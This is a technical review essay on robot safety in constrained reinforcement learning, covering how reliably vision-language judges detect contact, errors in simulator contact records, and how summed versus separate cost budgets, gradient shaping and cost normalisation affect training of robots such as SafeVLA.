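The elbow presses on the shelf for 8 time steps, at a true cost of 8 against a physical budget of 4. A judge that detects 21% of such contacts would assign an average cost of about 1.7. The policy would appear well within budget, so the multiplier would fall and training would penalise contact with the shelf even less.

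False alarms make the judge's cost too high. A judge that gives a warning in 61% of safe situations would assign a cost of about 61 to a perfectly safe episode with 100 checks. With a cost budget of 5, the multiplier would keep rising however carefully the robot moved.

The benchmark also makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in use, because two thirds of its early-warning clips precede a collision. If only 50 of 1,000 moments did, the judge would raise about 580 false alarms in the other 950 at the same false-alarm rate. Even if it caught all 50 real cases, 92% of its alarms would be false.

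### Why depth images and extra cameras helped so little

Adding depth to the colour images barely changed the current-state scores from the first-person cameras, even though depth images record each visible surface's distance from the camera and so might be expected to show whether the robot is touching something. GPT-5.5 rose from 50.9% to 51.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 46.8% to 48.9%, while Gemini Robotics-ER fell from 49.6% to 46.4%. With depth alone, GPT-5.5 scored 38.3%.

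Wang and colleagues explain that the depth values measure distance from the camera, not from the robot's body. To judge contact from them, the model needs the camera's position on the robot, how far the body extends around it, and how small a gap counts as contact. The prompt gave the robot's rough size and the position of the arm camera, but no input related the depth values to the robot's shape.

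The written explanations show how the models miss some collisions. In one clip, a wall fills the arm camera's view during a collision, but the model discounts it on the grounds that the robot's body is behind the gripper, even though the prompt stated that the gripper is part of the body. In other clips, the model notes that a wall or doorway is very close but does not report a collision without visible overlap or deformation, which these cameras can't show.

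Adding third-person cameras helped two of the three models. GPT-5.5's F1 rose from 62% to 73% for contact with the person and from 35% to 43% for contact with the surroundings. Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved, but Gemini Robotics-ER did slightly worse.

Wang and colleagues also tried an overhead map of the room with the robot's and the person's paths drawn on it. This cut false alarms on near misses to 34% for GPT-5.5, 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6% for Gemini Robotics-ER. The map shows whether two paths are converging, which a close-up of a person's legs does not. However, it made the models worse at recognising current contact, since a marker for the robot's centre can't show whether its side is against a cupboard. A developer who wants both a warning and a contact label may need to give the judge different images for each.

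### What a person can't see either

The human expert did better than every model overall but also struggled to identify contact with the surroundings. With the first-person cameras, the expert's F1 for this type of contact was 34%, about the same as GPT-5.5's 35%. No camera showed the robot's whole body, and light contact left no visible trace. With all four cameras, the expert's F1 rose to 60%, although some of that gain may come from practice, because the expert labelled the two sets of clips in a fixed order.

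Some of the disagreement between judge and contact record therefore comes from the images, not the model. A better VLM could close the gap to the human expert, but it couldn't detect a contact that no camera shows. Fan and colleagues faced the same limit when they labelled their trials on the low-cost SO-101 arm from video. They counted a bystander object as disturbed only if it visibly moved or tipped, and ignored contact without motion.

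Even when the evidence was visible, the models lost a lot of accuracy by misjudging distance. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on real recordings of a wheeled robot among walking people, using motion capture to measure the true distances. The model had to say whether the robot was within a metre of the person wearing the camera. It was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its answers matched its own distance estimates in 49 of 50 clips, so it applied the one-metre rule correctly, but those estimates had a correlation of only 0.24 with the true distances. With only 50 clips, the margin of error on the 52% figure is about 14 percentage points.

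The best of three alternative prompts raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 3.3 points, which is within the noise. Two runs of the same question gave different labels to about 11% of the current-state clips, so the judge would sometimes assign different costs to identical behaviour.

### Why SafeStage's automatic labels match human ones

*SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports far better agreement, but between different kinds of judge. SafeStage has 97 simulated manipulation tasks, each with a specific hazard. In one, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate, but a bottle is standing on the can. The robot should move the bottle first, or the bottle will fall. An automatic evaluator decides whether each attempt was safe.

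In September 2026, Luo and colleagues compared these evaluators with people who watched videos of 240 attempts. Taking the human labels as correct, the evaluators had 96% precision, 99% recall and an F1 of 97%. Those percentages correspond to nine disagreements, seven of which were attempts that the evaluator called unsafe and the reviewers called safe.

The evaluators are rules, not VLMs, and they read the simulator's internal state, including the position of every object, which objects are touching and which are supporting others. They don't have to infer from pixels whether the can has moved or the bottle has fallen, which is the step where the models in TouchSafeBench went wrong.

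The task was also easier for the human reviewers. They knew which safety requirement to check, and they gave one label to a whole attempt instead of identifying the state at a particular moment. Many of the hazards have large, visible consequences, such as a stack of cans toppling. The evaluators exclude contacts that are weaker than 0.1 newtons or last a single frame, which removes some of the events viewers would be most likely to miss. Luo and colleagues still caution that reviewers may have overlooked brief contacts, which could explain some of the seven attempts that only the evaluator marked unsafe.

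People decided in advance what mattered, as with the tags that Fan and colleagues attach to each task, and the simulator measured whether the robot complied. Luo and colleagues give the example of a robot placing a hammer in a bin that contains something fragile. Their evaluator checks how close the hammer came to the fragile object, whether the two touched and where everything ended up, whereas a judge that relied on the objects' names might call this unsafe every time. The high agreement supports this kind of rule, but it doesn't show how well a VLM would judge the same videos.

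### Judging success is not judging safety

Many developers already have a VLM judge whether a robot completed its task, and use the verdict as a training reward. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how reliable these verdicts are on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. It reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that the model judges correctly, so guessing scores 0.50.

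The best of 13 models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77 in September 2026. The models did well when the result was obvious from which object had moved, but much worse when it depended on contact. On a set of assembly tasks, which involve steps such as inserting and twisting parts, the models averaged 0.52 and none scored above 0.60. A majority vote of the three strongest models reached only 0.55 on those tasks.

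Navasardyan and colleagues also read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model in the test. The model often identified the uncertain point but still answered "success". In one attempt to pick up grapes, the gripper never closed. The grapes looked held from one camera angle, but two others showed them still on the table. The model had all three views and answered "success". This was an informal reading of a small share of the errors, but it suggests that a judge can favour the positive answer when the images are ambiguous. In the early-warning results from TouchSafeBench, the errors tend to go the other way, so a developer can't assume that a judge will err in the same direction on a new question.

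Cropping the images to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

FailBench also shows why a judge's recall and false-alarm rate should both be reported. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, has a published accuracy of 81%, but failures made up 80% of that test set, so a model that always answered "failure" would have scored 80%. On the FailBench clips from its own source, RoboFAC-7B labeled all 30 failures correctly but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. A safety judge tested mainly on unsafe episodes could likewise look accurate while labeling most safe episodes unsafe.

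As in SafeVLA-Bench, many successful attempts in SafeStage were unsafe (71% under the standard instructions). Failed attempts can also be safe. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the VLA π0.5 on simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles. At the easiest level, it failed 42% of attempts, but only 2.7% of all attempts ended in a collision. Most of the failures were safe, such as running out of time or reaching for the wrong object.

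LIBERO-Safety tests both semantic and physical safety, but it doesn't show how often the two signals disagree, because no episode has both a semantic and a physical verdict. For physical safety, Cui and colleagues ran eight VLAs in simulation and ended the episode at any violation. For semantic safety, they showed two other models a still image with an instruction and recorded how often the models refused dangerous requests. RoboBrain 2.0 refused 80% of openly malicious instructions but only 20% of those with a subtle trap, while RynnBrain refused 56% and 36%, respectively. The refusal rate counts only dangerous instructions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

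### Newer models

The models in TouchSafeBench date from the first half of 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. Nobody appears to have published TouchSafeBench scores for it or for other newer models, so current judges may do better than the figures above suggest.

In the closest recent test, *Watch, Don't Glance*, Hanif, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven open-weight models about simulated videos of moving objects, liquids and hidden items in November 2026. The best, Qwen3.6-27B, answered 55.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.1% for always choosing the most common answer. Some clips contained a single event that broke the rules, such as water flowing in an impossible direction. No model detected these events reliably. Some almost always answered that nothing was wrong, and others raised many false alarms. The test doesn't involve robot contact. It also probably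 understates what these models can do with more time, because Hanif and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could.

GPT-6 Astra can handle contact well when it gets force and touch data as well as images. In *Contact Harness*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) connected it to a real robot arm with cameras, force readings and touch sensors in the gripper. They gave the model written instructions to work out whether contact had occurred, whether it was in the intended place and whether it was going as expected. The robot fully inserted 136 of 150 connectors, from power plugs to Micro-USB, without extra training of the model.

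This doesn't measure how accurately GPT-6 Astra recognises contact, because a separate controller also limited the force during each movement. But Shan and colleagues explain why the model needs both camera images and force readings. Cameras often can't show whether a plug is touching the rim of its socket, and a force reading can't distinguish a plug going in from a plug hitting the casing. If the judge receives the force reading, though, its verdict is no longer independent of the physical cost, and an error in that reading can affect both.

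### When the contact record is wrong

TouchSafeBench treats the simulator's contact flags as the truth in all its scores. Other studies from autumn 2026 show that a simulator's record of contact can be wrong or depend on how the developer defines a collision.

*Successful but Unsafe* (2026) compares two ways of detecting collisions in simulated robots that follow spoken-style directions: the physics engine's contact flag and a measure based on the robot's displacement. When the robots could slide along obstacles, the displacement measure classified 78–88% of the episodes with contact as collision-free. A judge that matched the contact flag perfectly would therefore disagree with the displacement measure in most of those episodes.

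The physics engine can also record contact when no visible surfaces touch. *VLPSA* (2026) points out that MuJoCo calculates contact from simplified shapes that can extend beyond an object's visible surface. For a VLA running on its own, 89% of the recorded collisions were real by the paper's test, which mainly checks whether the visible surfaces overlap. With a safety filter that steers the arm away from obstacles, the share fell to 41%, because the filter prevented many of the real collisions and false ones made up more of what remained. Similarly, as constrained training makes a robot safer, more of its remaining physical cost may come from contacts that a judge is right to ignore.

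A faulty contact can even move objects. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a case in the RoboTwin benchmark in which the simulator registered a can as overlapping a thin wall and corrected the overlap in a single step. This added 2.4 joules of energy to the slowly drifting can, which shot away although the robot was not touching it. A cost based on displacement or damage could penalise the robot for this. With the affected episodes included, one policy had a 90% success rate and another 83%. Excluding those episodes changed the rates to 96% and 98%, which reversed the ranking, but new runs in the repaired simulator showed no clear difference between the policies. The paper's automatic detector for such faults also needs checking by eye, because on two other benchmarks human reviewers found a real fault in fewer than a third of the episodes it flagged.

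## One summed budget or a separate budget for each cost

Suppose the robot with the mug may spend an average of up to 8 time steps per episode above the laptop and, under a separate budget, up to 2 steps pressing on something with more than 20 newtons. A single budget of 10 steps for both would be simpler and have the same total, but it would allow different behaviour.

### What a summed budget allows

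Write J_s and J_p for the expected semantic and physical costs, and d_s and d_p for their budgets. Any policy that meets both separate budgets also meets the summed one, because adding J_s ≤ d_s and J_p ≤ d_p gives

J_s + J_p ≤ d_s + d_p

The reverse doesn't hold, as these invented policies show.

| Policy | Semantic cost (budget 8) | Physical cost (budget 2) | Total (budget 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
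| Crosses the laptop, elbow mostly clear | 8, met | 2, met | 10, met |
| Goes round the laptop, elbow on the shelf | 2, met | 8, exceeded | 10, met |
| Lingers above the laptop, elbow clear | 10, exceeded | 0, met | 10, met |

The second policy keeps the mug away from the laptop most of the time and stays within the summed budget, but the robot's elbow presses on the shelf for four times as long as the physical budget allows.

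Since the summed budget allows everything the separate budgets allow and more, the best achievable task reward is at least as high. Any extra reward comes from allowing more of whichever kind of harm saves the robot more effort. If squeezing past the shelf is quicker than crossing the laptop, training favours the shelf route, and the developer can't control how the budget is split between the two harms.

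The gap between a summed budget and separate budgets widens as costs are added. On a graph of two costs, with one on each axis, the separate budgets allow a rectangle and the summed budget allows a triangle that contains it. The rectangle covers 32% of the triangle when the budgets are 8 and 2, and at most half for any pair of budgets. With five costs, the separate budgets allow at most 4% of the region that the summed budget allows. These percentages aren't the odds of a violation, because real policies aren't spread evenly over the region, but they indicate how loosely a limit on a total constrains its parts.

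A developer can keep a single constraint and still guarantee both limits by dividing each cost by its own budget:

J_s/8 + J_p/2 ≤ 1

Neither fraction can then exceed 1, but this rule also rejects the first policy in the table, which meets both budgets. A robot that uses half its semantic budget may use at most half its physical budget.

### One price for every kind of harm

The Lagrangian shows what summing does to training. With a single budget of 10 and a single multiplier λ, it is

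J − λ(J_s + J_p − 10) = J − λ(J_s − 8) − λ(J_p − 2)

The right-hand side is the Lagrangian for separate budgets of 8 and 2, with the two multipliers forced to be equal. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a multiplier as the price of a violation. In those terms, a summed budget sets the same price for a step above the laptop as for a step pressing on the shelf.

With a summed budget, the single multiplier also can't respond to a problem with only one of the costs. Take the policy with a semantic cost of 2 and a physical cost of 8, and a step size of 0.01. With separate budgets, each update lowers the semantic multiplier by 0.06 (unless it is already zero) and raises the physical one by 0.06, so the penalty for excess force keeps growing. With a summed budget, the slack in one cost cancels the excess in the other, and the multiplier doesn't change. Weighting the costs before adding them, for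 example by counting each step of excess force four times, changes the ratio between the two penalties, but that ratio is still fixed in advance.

A shared budget also lets the judge's mistakes loosen or tighten the force limit. Suppose the judge catches only half of the steps above the laptop. A robot with true costs of 8 for the laptop and 2 for force would then have a measured total of 6, and it could press on the shelf for another 4 steps without going over 10. With separate budgets, the same judge would let the robot spend up to 16 steps above the laptop, but the force limit would still hold.

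False alarms have the opposite effect. If they add 6 to the semantic cost of every episode, only 4 of the summed budget of 10 is left for real violations of either kind. Under separate budgets, they would use up most of the semantic budget but not affect the physical one. All of this follows from the arithmetic, and no experiment has tested it. Given how often the VLMs in TouchSafeBench missed contacts or raised false alarms, these effects are a strong reason to give a fallible judge its own budget.

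### SafeVLA's five rules

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines separate budgets but uses a summed one in training. The researchers trained a mobile robot with an arm in simulated homes to find an object, pick one up, or do both in turn. They started from SPOC, a policy trained by imitation, and continued with reinforcement learning for 15 to 25 million steps. The robot incurred a cost of 1 each time it broke one of five rules.

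| Rule | What the simulator counts as a violation |
|---|---|
| Corner | The robot collides in a confined space, where it can reach few of the surrounding points on the map |
| Blind spot | The robot hits an object that it saw recently but can't see now |
| Fragile collection | The robot disturbs an object in a dense cluster of movable objects |
| Critical point | The robot disturbs an object that was already unstable |
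| Dangerous equipment | The robot disturbs an object on a list of hazards, such as a gas canister or a handsaw |

To find unstable objects, the simulator gives everything in the scene a tiny push, runs the physics for a few frames, records what moved, and returns everything to its original position.

None of the rules uses a VLM or a force measurement. As in SafeStage, people decided beforehand what matters, and the simulator checks whether the robot complied. One collision can break more than one rule.

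The main baseline is FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning to train the same starting policy for task success alone. A variant subtracts the safety costs from the reward. The table gives each method's success rate and average cost per episode.

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with costs subtracted | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
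| Find an object and pick it up | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

SafeVLA had the lowest cost and the highest success rate of the three on every task. The paper's headline figure, an 83.58% reduction in cost compared with FLaRe, matches the reduction in total cost across the three tasks. The third task's cost is more than two thirds of FLaRe's total, so it largely determines that percentage.

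The robot also stayed fairly safe when it failed at its tasks. In scenes with unfamiliar goals and instructions, where all the policies nearly always failed, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe. Much of the benefit depended on training in homes full of hazards. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in simple one-room scenes instead, its cost on the object-finding task rose to 5.0 and its success rate fell to 64.5%. The adjustable multiplier also helped, giving a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that met the same cost limit. Zhang and colleagues also ran the pick-up policy on a real two-armed robot, where it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, but they give no violation rates for this test.

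### Five budgets on paper, one in training

Zhang and colleagues define the problem as a CMDP in which each cost has its own budget, and their Lagrangian has a multiplier for each constraint. The training procedure in their appendix instead adds the costs together at every step, then updates one multiplier against one budget. For the object-finding task, they set that budget to about 2.3 per episode, which is 20% of the 11.6 at which FLaRe's cost had settled.

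They also published each rule's share of the cost. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the budget each rule would have if it were set separately at 20% of FLaRe's cost for that rule.

| Rule | SPOC | FLaRe | SafeVLA | 20% of FLaRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 | 1.558 |
| Blind spot | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 | 0.746 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 | 0.004 |
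| Fragile collection | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Critical point | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 | 0.044 |
| Total | 13.279 | 12.010 | 1.770 | 2.402 |

Corners and blind spots account for 96% of FLaRe's cost. The other three rules add only 0.49, well below the budget of 2.3. A robot that improved on corners and blind spots as much as SafeVLA did would therefore have met the constraint, with a total of about 2.1, even if it got no better at avoiding fragile objects, unstable objects or dangerous equipment.

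SafeVLA mostly didn't exploit this gap. Its cost for fragile collections was 90% lower than FLaRe's, and its cost for critical points was 75% lower. This is probably because all five rules involve bumping into or disturbing things, so a robot that moves more carefully breaks all of them less often.

Dangerous equipment is the exception, with a cost that rose from 0.020 for FLaRe to 0.065 for SafeVLA. Zhang and colleagues describe a consistent improvement across all five rules, which is true relative to SPOC, the policy they started from. If the breakdown covers the 200 test homes for this task, the two costs correspond to about 4 violations for FLaRe and 13 for SafeVLA. Even if every violation were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven about 5% of the time. One robot stuck against a grill could account for several violations, so the increase may well be noise.

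SafeVLA's policy would meet two of the separate budgets in the last column and break three, although its total cost is well within the summed budget. These data from a trained robot show the same problem as the (2, 8) policy.

The total also gives every violation the same weight, so scraping a wall in a tight corner adds as much to it as knocking over a gas canister. Zhang and colleagues chose yes-or-no costs because severity depends so much on context, and they suggest adding severity weights in future work. Weights would make the rare hazards count for more in the total, but a robot could still offset more of one kind of harm with less of another.

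### Why developers add costs together

The dangerous-equipment row also shows why summing is attractive. A budget of 0.004 allows one violation in 250 episodes. In SafeVLA's settings, 32 simulated robots take 128 steps each between updates, only as many steps as seven full-length episodes. At FLaRe's rate of one violation in 50 episodes, most of these batches would contain no violations.

A separate multiplier for this rule would behave erratically. At SafeVLA's step size of 0.035, each batch without a violation would lower the multiplier by 0.00014, while a single violation in seven episodes would raise it by about 0.005. Reversing that increase would take about 35 batches without a violation. The summed cost is around 12 per episode before safety training, so every batch provides a signal for updating the multiplier. The summed cost becomes sparser as the robot improves, but more slowly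 than its rarest component.

Rare costs are also hard to predict. Most of these methods train a critic, a network that estimates how much cost will follow from the current situation, and use it to identify which actions increased the expected cost. A summed cost needs only one critic, trained on all the violations, whereas five separate costs need five critics, and the one for dangerous equipment would have almost no examples to learn from.

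Then somebody has to choose the budgets. A rule such as "20% of the baseline" is easy to apply to one total, but applying it to each cost separately gives figures like 0.004, which nobody would have picked deliberately. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) train a policy that takes the budget as an input, so a developer can change the budget after training and see how much reward each extra unit of cost would add. They present the method for a single constraint and describe the extension to several as straightforward.

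As a compromise, a developer could check each cost against its own budget and add up only the costs that exceed their budgets. For the policy with costs of 2 and 8, only the physical cost would count. The robot would still learn from a single combined signal, but unused semantic budget could no longer offset excessive force.

### Constraints that pull in different directions

With separate budgets, the training algorithm has to reconcile several corrections at once, and these may conflict. The mug robot can lower its semantic cost by crossing the laptop faster, because that cost increases with each step it spends there. But moving faster makes any impact harder, which raises the physical cost.

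Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave an early analysis of this problem in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Each cost has a gradient, the direction of change in the policy's parameters that would raise that cost fastest, and training moves the policy the opposite way. They compare two gradients by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. They call two constraints "conflicting" if the cosine is below a negative threshold and "redundant" if it is above a positive one.

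The paper's example is a car that has to stay in its lane, avoid other vehicles and keep above a minimum speed. In the situation illustrated, staying in lane and avoiding a collision require nearly the same correction, so those two constraints are redundant, while staying in lane conflicts with the minimum speed. These relationships depend on the current policy, so two costs may be redundant early in training and conflict later.

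Yao and colleagues argue that redundant constraints make a robot overcautious, because the algorithm applies nearly the same correction twice, and that conflicting constraints can leave it stuck in a poor compromise. Their method, GradS, thins out the gradients before each update:

1. It shuffles the constraints and keeps the first gradient.
2. It goes through the rest, keeping each gradient only if it is neither redundant nor in conflict with any already kept.
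3. It picks one of the kept gradients at random and scales it by the share of gradients that it kept.

They tested this on simulated robots, including cars and drones, with limits on collisions or boundary crossings, on high speed, and on low speed. They report better safety and higher reward than with the usual ways of combining the gradients.

The random choice is a weakness when one cost comes from a judge and the other from a force sensor. When their gradients conflict, GradS keeps only one of them for that update, at half strength, and is as likely to keep the judge's as the sensor's, even though the judge may be an unreliable VLM and the sensor a calibrated instrument. The dropped constraint can still affect later updates, because its multiplier keeps rising while its budget is exceeded, which makes its gradient larger whenever GradS selects it.

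Sometimes no policy that completes the task can meet every budget. Suppose the kitchen has only two routes. Crossing the laptop has a semantic cost of 6 and no physical cost, while squeezing past the shelf has a physical cost of 4 and no semantic cost. With a semantic budget of 3 and a physical budget of 1, neither route nor any mix of the two meets both budgets, because the robot would have to take the shelf route at least half the time to meet the first and at most a quarter of the time to meet the second. Under separate budgets, at least one multiplier keeps rising until the robot stops delivering the mug.

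A summed budget of 4 makes the same problem solvable, because the shelf route has a total cost of exactly 4. The robot then delivers every mug but presses on the shelf for four times as long as the developer intended. The separate budgets produce a useless robot, but they reveal that the limits are incompatible. *SafeDiSTL*, a method from October for teams of robots that carry a shared load, caps the multipliers for each robot's own obstacle and workspace limits at 2. This kind of cap stops the penalty from growing indefinitely, though an impossible constraint would still go unmet.

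If the physical budget were 2 instead of 1, neither route alone would meet both budgets, but the robot could meet both by choosing each route half the time, for average costs of 3 and 2. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy under several constraints may have to be random for this reason. Separate average budgets therefore allow a kitchen robot to decide at random which of the two limits to break in each episode, which a developer may not want.

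### Keeping a running account for each cost

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, don't use multipliers. Their method, budget-conditioned reachability, tracks the robot's remaining budget and rules out actions that would exceed it. It learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, so the robot doesn't have to try unsafe actions during training.

For a single cost, the method first trains a critic to estimate Q*(s, a), the lowest expected future cost that the robot can achieve if it takes action a in state s and then does everything possible to avoid further cost. If δ is the remaining budget, the robot may take an action only if

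Q*(s, a) ≤ δ

The policy can maximise reward among the actions that pass. After each step, the simplest version subtracts the cost c just incurred from the budget δ and divides by the discount factor γ, giving δ′ = (δ − c)/γ.

This works only if the outcome of each action is certain. Otherwise, bad luck could leave the robot with too little budget for any action. For uncertain outcomes, the method sets the new budget to the lowest expected cost from the state the robot actually reached, plus whatever slack it had before:

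δ′ = V*(s′) + (δ − Q*(s, a))/γ

Here V*(s′) is that lowest expected cost. The robot always has an action that fits within the remaining budget, and Brahmanage and Kumar prove that the expected total stays within the original budget. The total for a single episode can still exceed that budget.

Their appendix extends the method to several costs. Each cost has its own critic and its own remaining budget, and the robot may take an action only if the action passes the check for every cost. When the mug is above the laptop for a step, only the semantic budget shrinks, so the robot can't use the budget left for one kind of harm to cause more of the other. The critics don't depend on the task reward or on each other, so a developer can train them in parallel.

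The guarantee that an affordable action exists doesn't carry over, however. With one cost, the action that leads to the lowest future cost always passes if anything does. With two, the lowest future semantic cost and the lowest future physical cost may come from different actions. In the kitchen with two routes and remaining budgets of 3 and 1, the checks give:

| Action | Lowest future semantic cost (budget 3) | Lowest future physical cost (budget 1) |
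|---|---|---|
| Head for the laptop | 6, too high | 0, affordable |
| Head for the shelf | 0, affordable | 4, too high |

The robot's position looks safe for each cost alone, because some route has a cost of zero, but no action passes both checks. Brahmanage and Kumar's proof that an action within the limit exists covers only a single cost, and the failure with two costs is derived here from their definitions. Their main benchmark results also use a single cost. The method kept the average cost within the limit on all 38 tasks, which is encouraging for the basic idea but doesn't test the extension to two costs. A robot that used the method with a judge and a force sensor would need a fallback, such as stopping, for states where no action passes both checks.

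### Putting the costs on a common scale

Even with a separate multiplier for each cost, the algorithm has to combine the costs into one update, so their units matter. DamageSim can take 100 points off a wine glass in one step, while a judge may give scores between 0 and 1.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) studies this problem for GRPO, a popular algorithm that works without a critic. GRPO makes a group of attempts from the same starting point. It calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a high advantage more likely.

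With several costs, a developer can combine first and normalise afterwards, or normalise each signal separately and then combine. Girgis and colleagues prove that combining first changes the multipliers' effect. The effective weight on cost k becomes

λ_k × σ_k / σ_S

where σ_k is the spread of that cost within the group and σ_S is the spread of the combined signal. A cost that varies a lot gets more weight than its multiplier implies. And because every multiplier affects σ_S, raising one of them also changes the weight on the reward and on all the other costs.

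They recommend normalising separately, and their experiments mostly support this. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while limiting contact with lava and time spent on a low battery to 1% each. Combining first drove both violations almost to zero early in training and kept them there, even though the multipliers were small. Normalising separately let the agent use its budget, and training was more consistent between runs.

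They also trained a model to plan driving routes, with a target of 99% for each of three safety constraints. In ordinary scenes, the version that normalised separately stayed within the drivable area 92.8% of the time and the version that combined first did so 88.7% of the time, so neither reached the target. A standard Lagrangian method with a learned critic avoided at-fault collisions more often than either (98.6% of scenes, compared with about 96%) but made less progress along the route.

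Separate normalising has a side effect that matters for a judge. Suppose the robot makes eight attempts with the mug. One breaks the glass, for a physical cost of 100. In another, the judge briefly suspects a problem and gives a semantic cost of 0.1. The other six have no cost. With both multipliers at 1 and the task reward left out, the advantages are:

| Attempt | Combine first | Normalise separately |
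|---|---|---|
| Breaks the glass | −2.65 | −2.27 |
| Gets a faint warning from the judge | +0.375 | −2.27 |
| Each of the other six | +0.378 | +0.76 |

If the algorithm combines the costs before normalising, the warning makes almost no difference to the update because the cost of the broken glass is so much larger. If it normalises them separately, the warning counts exactly as much as the broken glass, because dividing by the spread removes the size of a cost. A rare, minor cost then has as much effect as a rare, serious one. This follows from the formula that Girgis and colleagues use, but it isn't one of their findings. They use only yes-or-no costs, so a score of 0.1 can't occur in their experiments.

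The multipliers provide some protection because they respond to the original costs. If the judge's average cost stays under budget, its multiplier falls and the faint warnings have less influence. But the multiplier takes time to fall, and the multipliers in this method are shares that add up to 1, so none ever reaches zero.

Yes-or-no costs have a related problem. If one attempt out of eight has a violation, that attempt's cost is 2.65 standard deviations from the group's average. If four attempts have one, each is only 1 standard deviation away. Rarer violations therefore have more influence, which is useful for a real event like a broken glass but harmful when the violation is a false alarm. If the elbow presses on the shelf in all eight attempts, the spread is zero and the group provides no signal about the shelf.

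*SafeDojo* also normalises reward and cost separately, but it has only one cost and one multiplier, so no cost can outweigh another. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) scales each cost, combines the scaled costs with the reward, and then normalises the result. A developer with a judge and a force sensor could divide each cost by its own budget instead of by its spread. A broken glass would then still count as far worse than a faint warning, as long as the budgets reflect how serious each harm is.

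### The comparison nobody has run

No published experiment appears to compare summed and separate budgets on a robot with one cost from a judge and another from measured force. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) trains policies with a vision-language signal alongside a measured cost but doesn't compare the two budget designs.

A summed budget permits more harm of one kind than separate budgets do, but the arithmetic doesn't show how often a trained robot would cause that extra harm. SafeVLA's robot mostly didn't, but a judge's cost and a force cost may have much less in common than SafeVLA's five rules. Keeping the mug away from the laptop doesn't keep the elbow off the shelf, and it makes contact more likely if the robot has to take a narrower path.

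## Charging the same harm twice

The judge and the force sensor may both charge the robot for the same broken wine glass, whichever budgets the developer chooses. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways this can happen.

| What happens | Judge's cost | Sensor's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mug hits the glass, and both signals respond at that step | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The judge warns for 5 steps as the mug approaches, then the mug hits the glass | 5 | 1 | 6 |
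| The mug hits the glass, and the judge flags the fallen glass for the next 30 steps | 30 | 1 | 31 |

The same broken glass adds a cost of 2, 6 or 31. Comparing the two signals step by step would reveal only the first kind of double counting, because the other two kinds place the costs on different steps.

### One collision, two rules

SafeVLA's five rules show how easily the first kind arises. In Zhang and colleagues' published pseudocode, the corner rule reports any collision in a confined space, and the blind-spot rule reports any collision with an object that was recently in view but isn't now.

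The two rules are applied independently, so both can count the same collision. Suppose the robot passes a chair in a narrow corner, turns away and backs into the chair. The collision breaks both rules. The training cost at each step is the sum of the five rule costs, so this single collision adds a cost of 2.

The total can go higher because the other three rules all use the same list of objects whose state has changed. If the robot bumped an unsteady gas canister standing among other loose objects in that corner, the pseudocode would allow a cost of 5. On their project page, Zhang and colleagues label one clip with three rules. In it, the robot gets stuck on the corner of a table, and the jolt disturbs fragile items on the table and a cabinet.

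The published costs limit how much overlap between the rules could matter, though they don't show how often it happens. FLaRe, the version trained for task success alone, had a cost of 7.79 for corners and 3.73 for blind spots. That means 11.52 distinct violations per episode if no collision broke both rules, and 7.79 if every blind-spot collision was also in a corner. The same calculation for SafeVLA gives between 1.09 and 1.63. Even between FLaRe's lowest figure and SafeVLA's highest, violations fell by 79%, so double counting can't explain SafeVLA's improvement.

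Adding more rules would increase the overlap. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to examine unsafe behaviour and propose new rules. For five of the new rules, they then measured how many violations the original rules had already caught.

| New rule | Violations already caught |
|---|---|
| Hitting a wall | 100% |
| Improper contact with an electrical appliance | 99.5% |
| Getting stuck in a doorway or hitting it repeatedly | 99.2% |
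| Making an object fall | 96.7% |
| Moving without progress, such as spinning on the spot | 95.3% |

Zhang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the original rules are representative. It also means that a developer who added the new rules to the sum would mostly be counting the same incidents again. SPOC, the policy the researchers started from, had a cost of 13.5 under the original rules and 9.6 under the new ones. The costs under all ten rules would add up to about 23, although the original rules had already caught at least 95% of the violations of each new one.

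GPT-4 also labelled individual accidents in the study. Each accident got only one label because GPT-4 was prompted to choose the category that fitted best, but the training cost has no step for choosing a single category.

### What an exact duplicate does to training

Suppose the judge and the sensor respond to exactly the same events, so that both have an expected cost of J. With a summed budget d, the constraint becomes

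J + J ≤ d, so J ≤ d/2

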